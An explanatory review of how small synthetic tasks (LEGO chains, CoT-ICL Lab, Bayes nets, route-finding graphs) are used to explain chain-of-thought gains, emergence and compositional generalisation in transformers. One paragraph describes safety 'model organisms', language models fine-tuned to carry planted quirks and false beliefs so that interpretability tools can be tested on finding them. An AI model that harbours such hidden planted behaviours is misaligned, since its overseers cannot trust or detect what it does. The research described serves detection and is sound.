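# Toy control tasks as explanations of neural network behaviour: chain of thought, emergence, nonlinear representations and compositional generalisation

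## What a toy control task is, and what it is used to explain

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, often answer a question more accurately if they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. It is not obvious why this helps, because the model gets no outside information between the question and the answer, and the same network that writes the steps could have answered immediately.

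Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, illustrate the puzzle with a model that is trained on Wikipedia and asked, "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages on countries seldom mention the weather in the capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can then continue with text like that on the Paris page. A model that answers at once has to connect France with an oceanic climate, and the two rarely appear together in its training text. On this account, the steps help because facts in the training data come in small overlapping clusters, and the steps lead from one cluster to the next.

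Writing out intermediate steps may improve a language model's answers because of how its training data is structured, or because the steps give the model more computation before it commits to an answer, whatever the data looks like. These explanations are hard to tell apart in a commercial chatbot, so Prystawski and colleagues built a toy task. They invented networks of 100 yes-or-no variables that influence one another, and trained language models on samples that each showed only some of the variables. They varied whether the variables in a sample were close neighbours in the network, and found that intermediate steps improved the answers only when the models were trained on samples of close neighbours.

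A toy control task is a small artificial task whose designers know all its rules and can vary one suspected cause of a model's behaviour while holding everything else fixed.

### Why the cause is hard to find in a large model

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that neural networks are hard to explain because they are complex, not because they are opaque. They point out that an experimenter can record every weight (the adjustable numbers that training sets), all internal activity and every update. But the network's design, the data and the learning rule all interact, and so far no one has found a simple description of the data. *Transparency at the Source* (2023) makes the related point that in studies that start from English text, the process that generated the text is unknown. Even a researcher who read all of a model's training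 text would therefore have no rule to compare the model against.

Natural text also varies in many respects at once. Suppose someone suspects that worked solutions in the training text make steps useful, and deletes those solutions to test the idea. This also removes most of the algebra and much of the vocabulary, and either loss could explain a change in the model. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, calls such data "skills-mixed" and reports that in models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), a different random starting point or data order can move accuracy by 2 to 4%. The gains that researchers would like to credit to a better design are often around 2%. No model at this scale could manage the simplest two-step inference either. Given the birth years of three people, and the information that three others share those years, the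 models could only guess when the others were born. Such models cannot be used to study what affects reasoning, and models that can reason are too expensive to retrain many times with one change each time.

Allen-Zhu's remedy is to replace natural text with synthetic tasks, much as physicists use frictionless planes and vacuum chambers. One of these tasks, Mano, is arithmetic with each operator written before its operands. For example, "+ * a b − c d" means (a × b) + (c − d), and the answer is the remainder after division by 23. A program can generate any number of these expressions, the correct answer is always known, and the researcher can lengthen the expressions without changing anything else. Small networks can learn such tasks, which makes it practical to run many experiments.

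Toy control tasks give up some realism. *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages* (2021) describes the choice of training language as a trade-off between realism and control, and favours control. Its simple invented grammars leave out constructions that any natural language has, but when a network handles two of these grammars differently, the experimenters can make a causal claim about why. The Transmitter's *Not playing around*, an essay in defence of tiny models in neuroscience, concedes that some phenomena arise only at scale. Each result from a toy task therefore needs separate evidence that the same cause operates in a large model.

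### Control, and three look-alikes

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) explains especially clearly what "control" means here. The experimenters kept the task, the network and the training procedure the same and changed only how often problems of each difficulty occurred, so any systematic change in the learning curve had to come from the mix of difficulties. The data-generating process is the explicit rule that produces the examples, and the factor under test is the one property that the experimenter varies (here the mix). A control condition is a matched run in which the experimenter removes or scrambles the suspected cause.

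A benchmark scores a finished model whose training the examiner did not vary, so a failure shows what the model cannot do but not why. Some benchmarks are small and artificial, which makes them easy to mistake for toy control tasks. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) describes the bAbI collection, which has 20 sets of questions in a deliberately limited vocabulary, each aimed at one kind of reasoning. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tests commercial models on a synthetic counting task through their ordinary public interfaces. In both cases somebody knows the rule behind the questions, and the same questions could serve in a toy control task if someone trained networks on them and changed one thing about the training.

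*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses the phrase "control task" in a different sense. It is about probes, small models that researchers train to read a piece of information out of a network's internal activity. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the network may have encoded the difference, or the probe may have learned it on its own. Hewitt and Liang's control task gives every word in the vocabulary one of 45 random labels, the same number as the real grammatical tags, and trains the probe to predict them. Random labels reflect nothing about language, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. One popular kind of probe, itself a small neural network, scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones. A simpler linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the first was much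 better at memorising random labels, so only the linear probe is much use as evidence about the network.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this check to chains of thought, where a probe might score well merely by detecting position in the chain. Hewitt and Liang, however, control only the probe. The network they examined had learned from ordinary text, and they did not vary how it was produced. A toy experiment that relies on probes needs both their check and a control condition of its own.

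Then there are model organisms, a term borrowed from biology. In AI safety it usually means a ready-made language model that researchers have fine-tuned, that is, trained a little further on narrow data, until it shows a behaviour of their choice. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, made models that believe false facts about baking cakes, favour Italian food, or bring up submarines whenever the talk is of military matters. The purpose is to see whether tools for inspecting networks can find the planted quirk. Their 61 models gave reason for doubt: how easily the tools found a quirk depended heavily on the training technique, even among models that showed the quirk about equally often. Researchers who use a model organism know the behaviour they planted. They do not know the rules behind everything else the model absorbed before, and in a toy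 control task they do. (Usage is loose. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply "model organism" to any network that many people study in depth, including a small one that adds numbers and wraps round like a clock.)

### From Elman's letters to the transformer

The Transmitter traces tiny models to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used one to three hidden neurons to show how a circuit could compute logical functions. Today's toy tasks developed from work on language and next-token prediction, in which a network receives the beginning of a sequence and estimates which token comes next. The training program compares the estimate with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

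In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained recurrent networks this way on sequences he made up. His network reads one item at a time and also receives a copy of its own internal activity from the previous step, so earlier items can affect later predictions. To make one sequence, he put the letters b, d and g in random order, then replaced every b with "ba", every d with "dii" and every g with "guuu". After a g, three u's are certain, but the consonant after them is random. The network's error was low on vowels and high on consonants. It could predict that a consonant was due, but not which one.

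Elman then trained a network on 10,000 two- and three-word sentences with a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word was an arbitrary string of bits that carried no information about its meaning or grammar. After training, he averaged the network's internal activity for each word and grouped the words by similarity. They fell into nouns and verbs, and the nouns into animate and inanimate. The natural reading is that the network learned these classes from word order, since the input contained no other clues to them. In a footnote, however, Elman reports a warning from Tony Plate that words of one class tend to follow similar words, so the averaging could produce such groups even in a network that had learned nothing. Elman replied that one should check the groups on single occurrences of words.

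Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had trained an earlier version of the same design on strings from a finite-state grammar, in which a few states determine which letters may come next. The network could learn to recognise valid strings perfectly. The survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that several of Elman's methods are still in use and that he recognised the limits of his work on generalisation. *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding* (2019) rightly calls his languages "tiny, toy languages".

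Later studies used bracket languages to test generalisation. In *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, Sennhauser and Berwick (2018) generated a million strings of nested square and curly brackets, each 100 characters long, and trained LSTMs (recurrent networks with gates that regulate what the memory keeps) to predict which type of bracket must close next. With 50 internal units, the error was 0.38%. They then trained networks only on strings in which the opening bracket lay 2, 6, 10, 14 and so on characters back, and included the distances in between in the test. With 10 units, the error on the missing distances was on average 5.4 times as high as on the familiar ones. Sennhauser and Berwick concluded that the networks had not learned the underlying rules.

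Sennhauser and Berwick's experiment illustrates three terms that recur in this literature. A test is out of distribution if its examples differ from the training data in some specified respect, as the withheld distances do, and in distribution otherwise. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, so it has learned nothing from other data, although Sennhauser and Berwick first trained theirs on bracket strings half as long. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the starting weights. Sennhauser and Berwick repeated the test with 100 different sets of starting weights. Even the best result on the withheld distances was worse than almost all the results on the familiar ones, so one unlucky set of starting weights could not explain the difference.

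Recurrent networks did worse on a harder version of the task. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) tested them on recognising a language with two types of bracket, and the best LSTM reached 48.24% accuracy on short strings and 1.46% on long ones.

Arithmetic expressions nest like brackets but also have a value, so they can be used to test meaning as well as form. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, found that a recurrent network could work out nested sums with high accuracy, though accuracy fell somewhat as the sums grew longer. Most people now call their "diagnostic classifiers" probes. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, used a language of 14 symbols in which only the last digit of each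 result counts, so in ((6+2)−(3+7)) the left half is 8, the right half is 0 and the whole is 8. They reported every result for both a trained and an untrained network, the sort of comparison needed to address Plate's warning.

Most current language models are transformers, and so are most of the networks in recent toy experiments. A transformer is a stack of layers, and its depth is the number of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position in the text draw information from earlier positions, with more weight on some than on others, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Depth matters for the puzzle of the written steps because a transformer with 12 layers performs 12 rounds of this processing per token, however hard the question is. Each token of a written step adds another 12 rounds, and the transformer can use the step as input when it writes later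 tokens.

### The four phenomena

In this setting, a phenomenon is a regularity in network behaviour that needs explaining. For example, a model's error is often lower when it works through intermediate steps than when it answers immediately (direct prediction). This difference in error is called the reasoning gap. Toy experiments vary the data or the problem to find out when the gap appears.

Emergence is a sudden rise in performance on a task as data, model size or training grows. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) also requires that several tasks improve together, at the moment when the network learns some structure in the data-generating process. The paper uses the physics term "order parameter" for a measured quantity that shows whether such a structure has formed.

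Grokking is easy to confuse with emergence. In grokking, a network generalises to unseen examples long after it has memorised the training examples. This requires a fixed training set that the network sees many times. Lubana and colleagues point out that researchers generally study emergence on data that the network sees about once. The network then has nothing to memorise first, and they doubt that explanations of grokking based on memorisation will apply to emergence.

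Researchers disagree about how neural networks store what they learn. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks store concepts as directions in the space of their internal activity. The strong form of the hypothesis is that they store concepts only this way. The designer of a toy task knows what a network must keep track of to solve it, and so knows what to look for when testing the strong form.

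A network generalises compositionally when it handles new combinations of parts it learned separately. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) defines 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals or turning "run" into "running", and 38 composite tasks that chain such operations together. A model can perform each operation well and still fail at the composite task.

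## How a toy experiment is designed, and what it can show

Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, built a task in which a transformer must follow a chain of assignments. LEGO stands for Learning Equality and Group Operations, and a short problem looks like this:

d = −c; b = −a; c = +b; a = +1

Only the last clause contains a number, so a person would start there. If a is 1, then b is −1, c is also −1, and d is 1. The network has to give the value of every variable. It receives the clauses in random order and writes no intermediate steps, so it must follow the whole chain in a single pass through its layers.

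### From a phenomenon to a controlled comparison

The experimenter must first state the phenomenon precisely enough that a result could contradict it. "Transformers reason badly" is too vague, because almost any mistake would confirm it. Zhang and colleagues studied the effect of chain length. A network may answer new problems perfectly when the chains are as long as those in training, but fail when they are longer.

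The next step is to propose a cause. Following a chain means repeating one step, but BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, has separate weights in each of its 12 layers, so it would have to learn the step again in every layer. ALBERT, a variant of BERT, runs the same weights 12 times. If this is the cause, ALBERT should cope with longer chains and BERT should not. It is best to write such a prediction down before training, because two networks always differ in some way and it is easy to invent a reason afterwards. Zhang and colleagues saw the difference first and then proposed the explanation, so their later tests of it matter more than the original comparison.

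The data-generating process must let the experimenter measure the effect without bringing in other causes. Zhang and colleagues' program draws 12 letters, gives each the value 1 or −1 with equal probability, works out the signs that make the clauses true, and shuffles the clauses. Guessing is therefore right half the time at every point in the chain. All problems have 12 clauses, but during training the networks get feedback only on the first six variables of the chain. If they were instead trained on six clauses and tested on 12, BERT could fail even if it followed chains flawlessly, because it learns separately what each position in a text means and the longer problems would contain positions that never came up in training.

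Both networks learned the first six variables. BERT did only somewhat better than chance on the seventh. ALBERT was almost perfect on the seventh and eighth, and still better than chance on the ninth.

ALBERT also has far fewer weights than BERT, which could explain its advantage. As a control, Zhang and colleagues trained a BERT with layers an eighth as wide, which has about as many weights as ALBERT. It failed to learn the training chains, and its accuracy on the third variable was still near 50% after 200 passes through the data. They concluded that having fewer weights does not explain ALBERT's advantage. That is probably right, but the control does not isolate the effect of sharing weights, because the thin BERT is also much narrower than ALBERT. Redman, Johnson and Robinson (2026), in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning*, provide better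 evidence. They trained BERTs with fewer layers and fewer attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention), and none of these generalised to longer chains as well as the full ALBERT.

Another control concerned a shortcut. When the networks get feedback on all 12 variables, the last variable in the chain is among the first they get right, which is surprising if they are working along the chain. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the networks count minus signs. The last variable is easy to find because it appears only once, and its value is 1 if the number of minus signs is even and −1 if it is odd. The example above has two minus signs, so d is 1. Repeating the clause b = −a would change the count but not the answer, so a network that counts minus signs would get d wrong.

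To test whether the shortcut was harmful, they trained some networks on the first five variables plus the last, and others on the first five alone. The networks also trained on the last variable did worse on the next variables in the chain. Without the second group, they could not have told whether the shortcut was harmful or the task was just hard.

A single run of each network could not settle these questions. Zhang and colleagues repeated the main comparison three times, with new data and new starting weights. The accuracies varied considerably, but ALBERT extrapolated better than BERT every time. Redman and colleagues used four seeds and shorter chains, with four variables in training and six in the test, and again found that BERT performed at chance on chains longer than those in training. They then trained the same networks on two more tasks of the same form, and one of the four BERTs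 failed to learn them. If they had run only that seed, they might have reported that BERT cannot learn the later tasks.

### Checking how the network does it

Since Zhang and colleagues knew the value of every variable, they could train a linear probe at each layer to read those values. If a network resolves one clause per layer, the values should become readable one after another at a steady pace. ALBERT came closer to this pattern than BERT but did not match it exactly. From correct answers alone, the researchers could not have told whether a network works along the chain or counts signs.

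A probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe reads. To test that, the experimenter has to change something inside the network, as Zhang and colleagues did to explain the effect of pretraining. A BERT already trained on ordinary text learned LEGO much faster than one with random starting weights, and did far better on longer chains. Replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary symbols made no difference, which suggests that the advantage did not come from already knowing what those symbols mean.

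They then looked at the pretrained network's attention before it was trained on LEGO. In some heads, each token attended to other copies of the same token, and in others it attended to its neighbours. LEGO requires both, since the network must connect the b in one clause with the b in another and carry a value across the equals sign. So they took a BERT with random weights and trained two heads in each layer to produce these patterns on strings of random tokens. This network gained much of the advantage of pretraining without ever processing English text. They compared it with a network that kept its random weights, so it is possible that training two heads to produce any regular patterns would have helped.

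Nobody has yet run a comparable test of the idea that ALBERT works along the chain. Redman and colleagues examined small versions of both networks, with six layers and one attention head per layer. In ALBERT, each clause attended mainly to the clause before it in the chain. In BERT's later layers, attention concentrated on a single token in the first clause. This fits a loop in ALBERT and a shortcut in BERT, but Redman and colleagues acknowledge that causal evidence is missing. An experimenter could look for that evidence by replacing the internal activity for b, halfway through the layers, with the activity for the opposite value. If ALBERT works along the chain, its answers for c and d should flip and its answer for a should not.

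### CoT-ICL Lab: more properties to vary

Zhang and colleagues' version of LEGO involves no chain of thought. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) adds clauses that state answers, such as b = −1, so a network can write out the values one by one. But every variable still depends on exactly one other, so an experimenter cannot vary how tangled the dependencies are.

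Kothapalli, Firooz and Sanjabi (2025), in *CoT-ICL Lab*, separated these properties. Their networks receive 30 or 40 worked examples that all follow one hidden rule, and then have to apply the rule to a new question. Each example has four arbitrary input tokens followed by a chain of tokens, the last of which is the answer. A causal graph determines which earlier tokens each chain token depends on (its parents). For example, the first chain token might depend on the fourth input, and the third on the first chain token. A small random function then computes the token from its parents. Normally each sequence of examples has its own graph and functions, so the network has to work out the rule from the examples.

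Kothapalli and colleagues varied the vocabulary from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the chain from three to five tokens, and the number of parents per token from one to three, changing one property at a time. Longer chains and more parents each lowered accuracy. Their most informative comparison showed that the difficulty lay mostly in working out unfamiliar functions. Using the same functions in every sequence helped a great deal, while using the same graph helped only a little. When the functions stayed the same and each token had one parent, all the networks that wrote out steps reached perfect accuracy.

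With the functions fixed, the networks' last-layer attention also fell on the parents, more reliably as accuracy rose. But when every sequence had new functions, Kothapalli and colleagues found no such match, and attention went to the answers of earlier examples. Their evidence that attention follows the causal graph behind a chain of reasoning therefore comes only from the easier version of the task.

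### The transfer check

Without a transfer check, all these findings apply only to the toy tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran such a check. They built the attention patterns from LEGO into BERT, added a third pattern that LEGO does not require, and pretrained the network on ordinary text. With these fixed patterns in place of all the ordinary heads, the network scored 82.5 on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, compared with 88.2 for standard BERT. With a few ordinary heads kept, it scored 88.1 and needed less computation. The patterns are evidently useful for natural text, but not enough alone. The experiment did not test whether language models also take the shortcut.

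Kothapalli and colleagues tested whether pretraining on language helps with a toy task. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on CoT-ICL Lab, once from its pretrained weights and once from random weights. Without written steps, the pretrained model reached 25% accuracy and the randomly initialised one reached 8%. Pretraining therefore helped, but this does not show that language models handle language the way small networks handle the toy task.

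In *To Think or Not to Think*, Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2025) tested a finding from small networks on a large one. They first trained a 12-layer network only on examples with written steps. It then wrote its own steps and answered about 93% of questions correctly when the examples in its prompt also had steps, but only about 18% when none did. When only a third of the training examples on average had steps, accuracy without steps in the prompt was about 78%. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model pretrained on natural text, on similar puzzles made of random strings of letters. Training on a mix of examples with and without steps again more than doubled accuracy when the prompt contained no steps.

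Kothapalli and colleagues also made the models trained only on examples with steps answer without writing out steps first. As examples with steps became rarer in the prompt, the small networks got worse at this and Qwen got better. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If they had checked only the first result, the toy experiment would have looked like a better guide to Qwen than it was. Qwen was trained on natural text, but its puzzles were artificial too, so this check doesn't cover natural questions.

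### What a toy result can establish

The easiest claim to support is an existence proof, which shows that some network can do a certain thing. One successful run is enough, provided the test problems are absent from the training data and the experimenter knows the right answers. ALBERT's score on the seventh variable proves that a transformer can follow a chain beyond the length it got feedback on, but not how often transformers do so.

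A single case can also refute a universal claim. BERT is a counterexample to the idea that a network must have learned the rule if it correctly answers new problems of a familiar kind. Onion representations, in which a network stores the items of a sequence at different magnitudes, are a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. For such a refutation to hold, the evidence must rule out measurement error and the claim must be universal, because one exception doesn't refute a claim about most networks.

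To show that a cause is sufficient, the experimenter adds it, changes nothing else, and checks whether the effect follows across several random seeds. In the BERT with two trained heads per layer, for example, those heads were enough to produce much of the benefit of pretraining, in networks of that size and on that task.

Necessity is harder to establish. The experimenter has to show that the effect disappears without the cause and that nothing else can bring it back. In LEGO, neither shared weights nor pretraining is necessary for handling longer chains, because each works without the other. In CoT-ICL Lab, written steps made learning faster, but with less training they looked necessary. With a vocabulary of 256 tokens and 40 examples per sequence, the accuracy of a four-layer network without written steps had levelled off after 3.2 million training sequences. When Kothapalli and colleagues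 trained for three times as long, accuracy without steps rose sharply too. A claim of necessity therefore holds at most for the kinds of tasks, networks and amounts of training that researchers have tried.

A quantitative law predicts a number or a curve, and researchers have to test it in settings they did not use to fit it. Lubana and colleagues' percolation model, for example, predicts how the point of sudden learning shifts as the task grows. The loop explanation of LEGO also makes a numerical prediction. If a network resolves one clause per layer, it needs at least 20 layers for a chain of 20 variables. But Zhang and colleagues trained 12-layer networks on chains of 20 variables, with feedback on the first 14, and these networks generalised better than those trained on shorter chains. In further runs, the number of layers needed grew more slowly than the chain. So the networks cannot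 be resolving only one clause per layer. A network could save layers by merging clauses, since d = −c and c = +b together give d = −b before the network has resolved b.

### The case for solvable settings

Simon and colleagues want predictions like this to be the normal test of theories about neural networks. They call the theory they hope for "learning mechanics", and argue that it should begin, as much of physics did, with cases simple enough to solve exactly. Physicists had the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom. A counterpart in deep learning is the deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights:

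f(x) = W_L ⋯ W_2 W_1 x

Such a network can represent only linear functions, but the weights multiply one another, so training it is not a linear process. In 2014 Saxe and colleagues showed that, with suitable inputs and starting weights, the training of such a network splits into independent components. With two layers, and with time t in suitable units, the strength a of a component follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

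where s is the component's strength in the data. Growth is slow while a is near zero, then speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. A component with twice the strength takes roughly half as long to learn. The experimenter can draw the whole curve before training begins, and the measured curves matched it. A sudden rise in performance can therefore occur in a network with no attention, no language and nothing resembling reasoning.

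Simon and colleagues also value laws first found by measurement. One concerns λ, the curvature of the error as the weights change. In the simplest case, each update multiplies the distance from the lowest point by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (the size of each update). Once λ exceeds 2/η, the weights overshoot further each time. In experiments with three network designs, the curvature rose during training and then stayed close to 2/η. A plateau at half that value would have counted against overshooting as the explanation.

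LEGO allows no such exact prediction, because nobody can calculate BERT's learning curve on it in advance. But a deep linear network could not solve LEGO, because multiplying signs is not a linear operation. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that solvable models that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs exist only for special cases, and that no common framework connects them.

Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of one part can be useful long before there is a theory of the whole. This is their reply to the obvious objection that language models are far too complicated for this approach. Their best example is a rule for adjusting the learning rate as networks get wider, which lets engineers tune a small network and reuse the setting in a large one.

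They also want the theory to be "humble", meaning explicit about where it stops working, and they expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. This is a problem for toy tasks, which are both small and handcrafted. If a law holds in large networks but fails in a toy, the toy may be an exception, and the failure is evidence against the law only if the law was meant to cover networks that small.

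## Why steps help when training data is local

Prystawski and colleagues call the clustering of related facts the locality of experience. They note that human experience is also local, since people mostly see and hear what is near them in time and space. A learner with such experience can estimate short-range relationships well but has little data on long-range ones. According to the locality hypothesis, written steps help because each one requires only a short-range estimate.

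### A chain of three variables

Take three yes-or-no variables, where A influences B and B influences C. B matches A 90% of the time, and C matches B 90% of the time:

P(B=1 | A=1) = 0.9
P(C=1 | B=1) = 0.9
P(C=1 | B=0) = 0.1

Some training samples contain A and B, others contain B and C, and none contains both A and C. The learner has to estimate how likely C is to be 1 when A is 1. If it goes through B, it adds up the two ways this can happen:

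P(C=1 | A=1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

This is the correct answer. A learner that answers immediately has no samples to estimate from, so it naturally falls back on the overall rate of C, which is 0.5 if A is 1 half the time.

Prystawski and colleagues compare three ways of getting such an estimate from one trained network. In direct prediction, the prompt gives the value of A and the network immediately gives a probability for C. In scaffolded generation, the experimenters name the right intermediate variables in the right order, and the network generates their values before it reaches C. In free generation, the network generates both the variable names and their values until it names C. For both stepwise methods, the experimenters average the probabilities from ten runs.

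Stepwise answers need to be averaged over several runs. In the three-variable chain, a single run usually writes B=1 and gives 0.9, and occasionally writes B=0 and gives 0.1, but the average over many runs approaches the true value, 0.82. In the experiments, stepwise answers based on only one or two runs had larger errors than direct prediction, and they had smaller errors only with more than three. When the intermediate fact is practically certain, as with the capital of France, one chain of thought should be enough.

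### What the theorem assumes

Prystawski and colleagues also prove that a reasoning gap must exist for chains of any length, if the training samples contain only neighbouring pairs. The proof is about an ideal learner, not a transformer. This learner chooses its predictions q to minimise the risk

R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

H is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly q predicts samples from another distribution. p is the distribution of the training data, and u is the uniform distribution, in which all sequences are equally likely. Minimising the first term fits q to the data, and minimising the second (the entropy regularisation) moves q towards u.

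Both terms apply to neighbouring variables, so the best q lies between the true probability and even odds. For distant variables only the second term applies, so the best q is even odds. Suppose that for neighbours, q gives the true probability a weight of 0.75 and even odds a weight of 0.25. The learner then estimates P(B=1 | A=1) as 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, and its estimates for C given B are off by the same amount. Estimating P(C=1 | A=1) through B gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, which is 0.14 below the true value of 0.82. The direct estimate of 0.5 is 0.32 below it.

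In general, if the weights along the chain multiply to λ, the stepwise error is 1 − λ times the direct error. It is always smaller, but only slightly smaller for long chains. With ten links of weight 0.75, λ is about 0.06, so the stepwise error is about 94% of the direct error.

Without the second term, the risk would not constrain predictions about pairs that never occur together, so a learner that put C given A at 0.82 would do no better than one that put it at 0.03. The term makes direct prediction fail by construction, because the ideal learner treats every pair separately and carries nothing over from A–B and B–C to A–C, though a real network might. The proof also requires the conditional probabilities to be balanced, as they are in the symmetric example above. Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that on withheld pairs real transformers tend towards the target's overall rate rather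 than even odds, and that their theorem does not explain this.

### The experiment

Prystawski and colleagues tested transformers with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables where arrows mark direct influence. Each net had 100 variables and 100 random arrows, and they set the probabilities so that most influences were fairly strong. If the influences were weak, distant variables would carry almost no information about each other, and a variable's overall rate would already be a good guess.

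They generated 100 nets and, in each, found the 50 pairs of non-neighbouring variables that were most informative about each other. They withheld 25 of these pairs, chosen at random, from training, and kept the 10 nets whose withheld pairs were the most informative. This selected the nets where steps were most likely to help, so the experiment can show that a reasoning gap exists, but not how often it would appear in arbitrary nets.

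To make a training sample, a program picked a central variable and took all variables within a randomly chosen number of arrows of it. It dropped each of these with 20% probability and wrote the rest in random order, in lines such as "X52=1". If both members of a withheld pair remained, it deleted one of them. For each net, Prystawski and colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, with 32.6 million weights, from scratch on a million samples. They used withheld pairs from all 10 nets to make 1,000 test questions.

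Two control conditions changed the training data. In the fully observed condition, each sample contained almost all the variables but left out one from each withheld pair. In the wrong-locality condition, the values came from one net and the neighbourhoods from another, so the samples were still small clusters, but the clusters did not reflect which variables influenced each other.

Another control changed the steps by having the network fill in values for irrelevant variables, as many as there were relevant ones in the scaffold. These irrelevant steps did not help, which suggests that steps helped here not only because extra tokens give a transformer more computation.

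Both stepwise methods clearly beat direct prediction when the training data had the correct local structure. With fully observed data, direct prediction and free generation improved slowly and almost identically. With the wrong locality, the networks did not learn even the short-range relationships properly. Prystawski and colleagues measured direct prediction's average squared error on informative pairs that they had not withheld. It was more than 0.05 after training with the wrong locality, compared with about 0.004 after correct local training. Stepwise prediction is unreliable if the individual links are wrong. It is also unnecessary for two variables that occur together when the links are as accurate as they were after correct local training.

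The networks trained on correct neighbourhoods were also good at choosing steps. Their freely chosen steps separated the two variables in 70% of cases, compared with 34% under wrong locality. Steps separate the variables if, once the steps' values are given, the starting variable adds no information about the target, as B separates A from C. Prystawski and colleagues conclude that local training is valuable partly because it leads networks to produce useful steps on their own.

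That is plausible, but it cannot be the main reason for the gap. The fully observed networks wrote separating steps in 69% of cases, probably because they wrote so many, but got almost no benefit. The locally trained networks failed to separate the variables in 30% of cases, yet their free generation was about as accurate as the ideal scaffold. The accuracy of the links may matter more. On pairs that occurred together, the fully observed networks had about three times the squared error of the locally trained ones.

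The measurements also show that networks do not always fall back on the overall rate when they answer directly. Under wrong locality, direct answers were close to that rate, with an average squared distance of 0.02 to 0.03. After correct local training, the distance was about 0.115, only slightly less than for free generation. It is unclear what these networks were doing instead.

Combining local data with steps also reduced the training needed to reach a given accuracy. Prystawski and colleagues trained a network on fully observed data, with no pairs withheld, so that it could learn every relationship directly. It needed about 650 million tokens to match the accuracy that a locally trained network reached with free generation after about 200 million. With still more training, direct prediction could be more accurate than generating steps.

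The gap was similar in networks with 4.5 million to 87 million weights, while one with under 9,000 weights could not learn the task. Prystawski and colleagues note that their networks had no worked examples in the prompt, so the findings apply less to prompting methods that supply them. They also note that the Bayes nets are very simple worlds, without the abstract principles people often use when they reason.

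### Finding a route

In *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024) used a map of 200 nodes connected by arrows instead of probabilities. The network received two nodes and had to classify whether a path of arrows led from one to the other. They trained one two-layer transformer on examples that spelled out the path, and another on examples with only the start, the goal and the answer. Both training sets included every arrow.

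Writing out the path improved accuracy, especially when the nodes formed ten layers with arrows only from each layer to the next, which made paths long. Khona and colleagues then capped the length of the training paths and tested the networks on nodes at least that far apart. Writing out the path improved accuracy more when the cap was lower. It helped less when they added arrows, since more pairs of nodes then had short paths between them.

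This fits the locality hypothesis, but the comparison is less well controlled than in the Bayes nets. Prystawski and colleagues obtained direct and stepwise answers from the same network, whereas here they come from separate networks trained on different text. The gap therefore also includes any effect of the second network never training on full paths. A lower cap also left fewer training examples.

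Khona and colleagues reduced the transformer to one layer with a single attention head and worked out how it chooses each step. It attended mainly to the goal and the current node. They then wrote a simple procedure that adds the network's internal vectors for those two nodes, moves to the node whose vector best matches the sum, and repeats. On 500 withheld pairs of nodes, the procedure was 99.8% accurate and the network 99.6%. The vectors roughly encode the distances between nodes, which also explains why the networks preferred short paths. The procedure uses only the current node and the goal at each step, without planning the whole path in advance, yet it reaches goals that never appeared with that starting point in training.

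A network that knows every link in a chain may still be unable to put the chain together. Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, separated these two abilities with a task called FTCT ("Fragmented at Training, Chained at Testing"). Letters have whole-number values, and each arrow between letters stands for an operation such as "add 1". In one chain, if A is 100, then B is 101 and C is 103. The training sequences contain only fragments of chains, such as A and B or B and C, mixed with irrelevant letters that have random values. At test time, the network has to produce the whole chain.

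Three-layer transformers almost always got the next value right when given the correct chain so far. But without a worked example in the prompt, they hardly ever wrote the right letters in the right order. One worked example with the same letters but different numbers fixed this in many versions of the task, even though the training data contained no full chain.

Two differences from FTCT probably help explain why the networks in the Bayes-net experiment managed without examples. FTCT's training sequences teach the network to write irrelevant letters among the relevant ones. Also, a missing letter in FTCT breaks the calculation, while an incomplete set of steps in a Bayes net still carries some information about the target.

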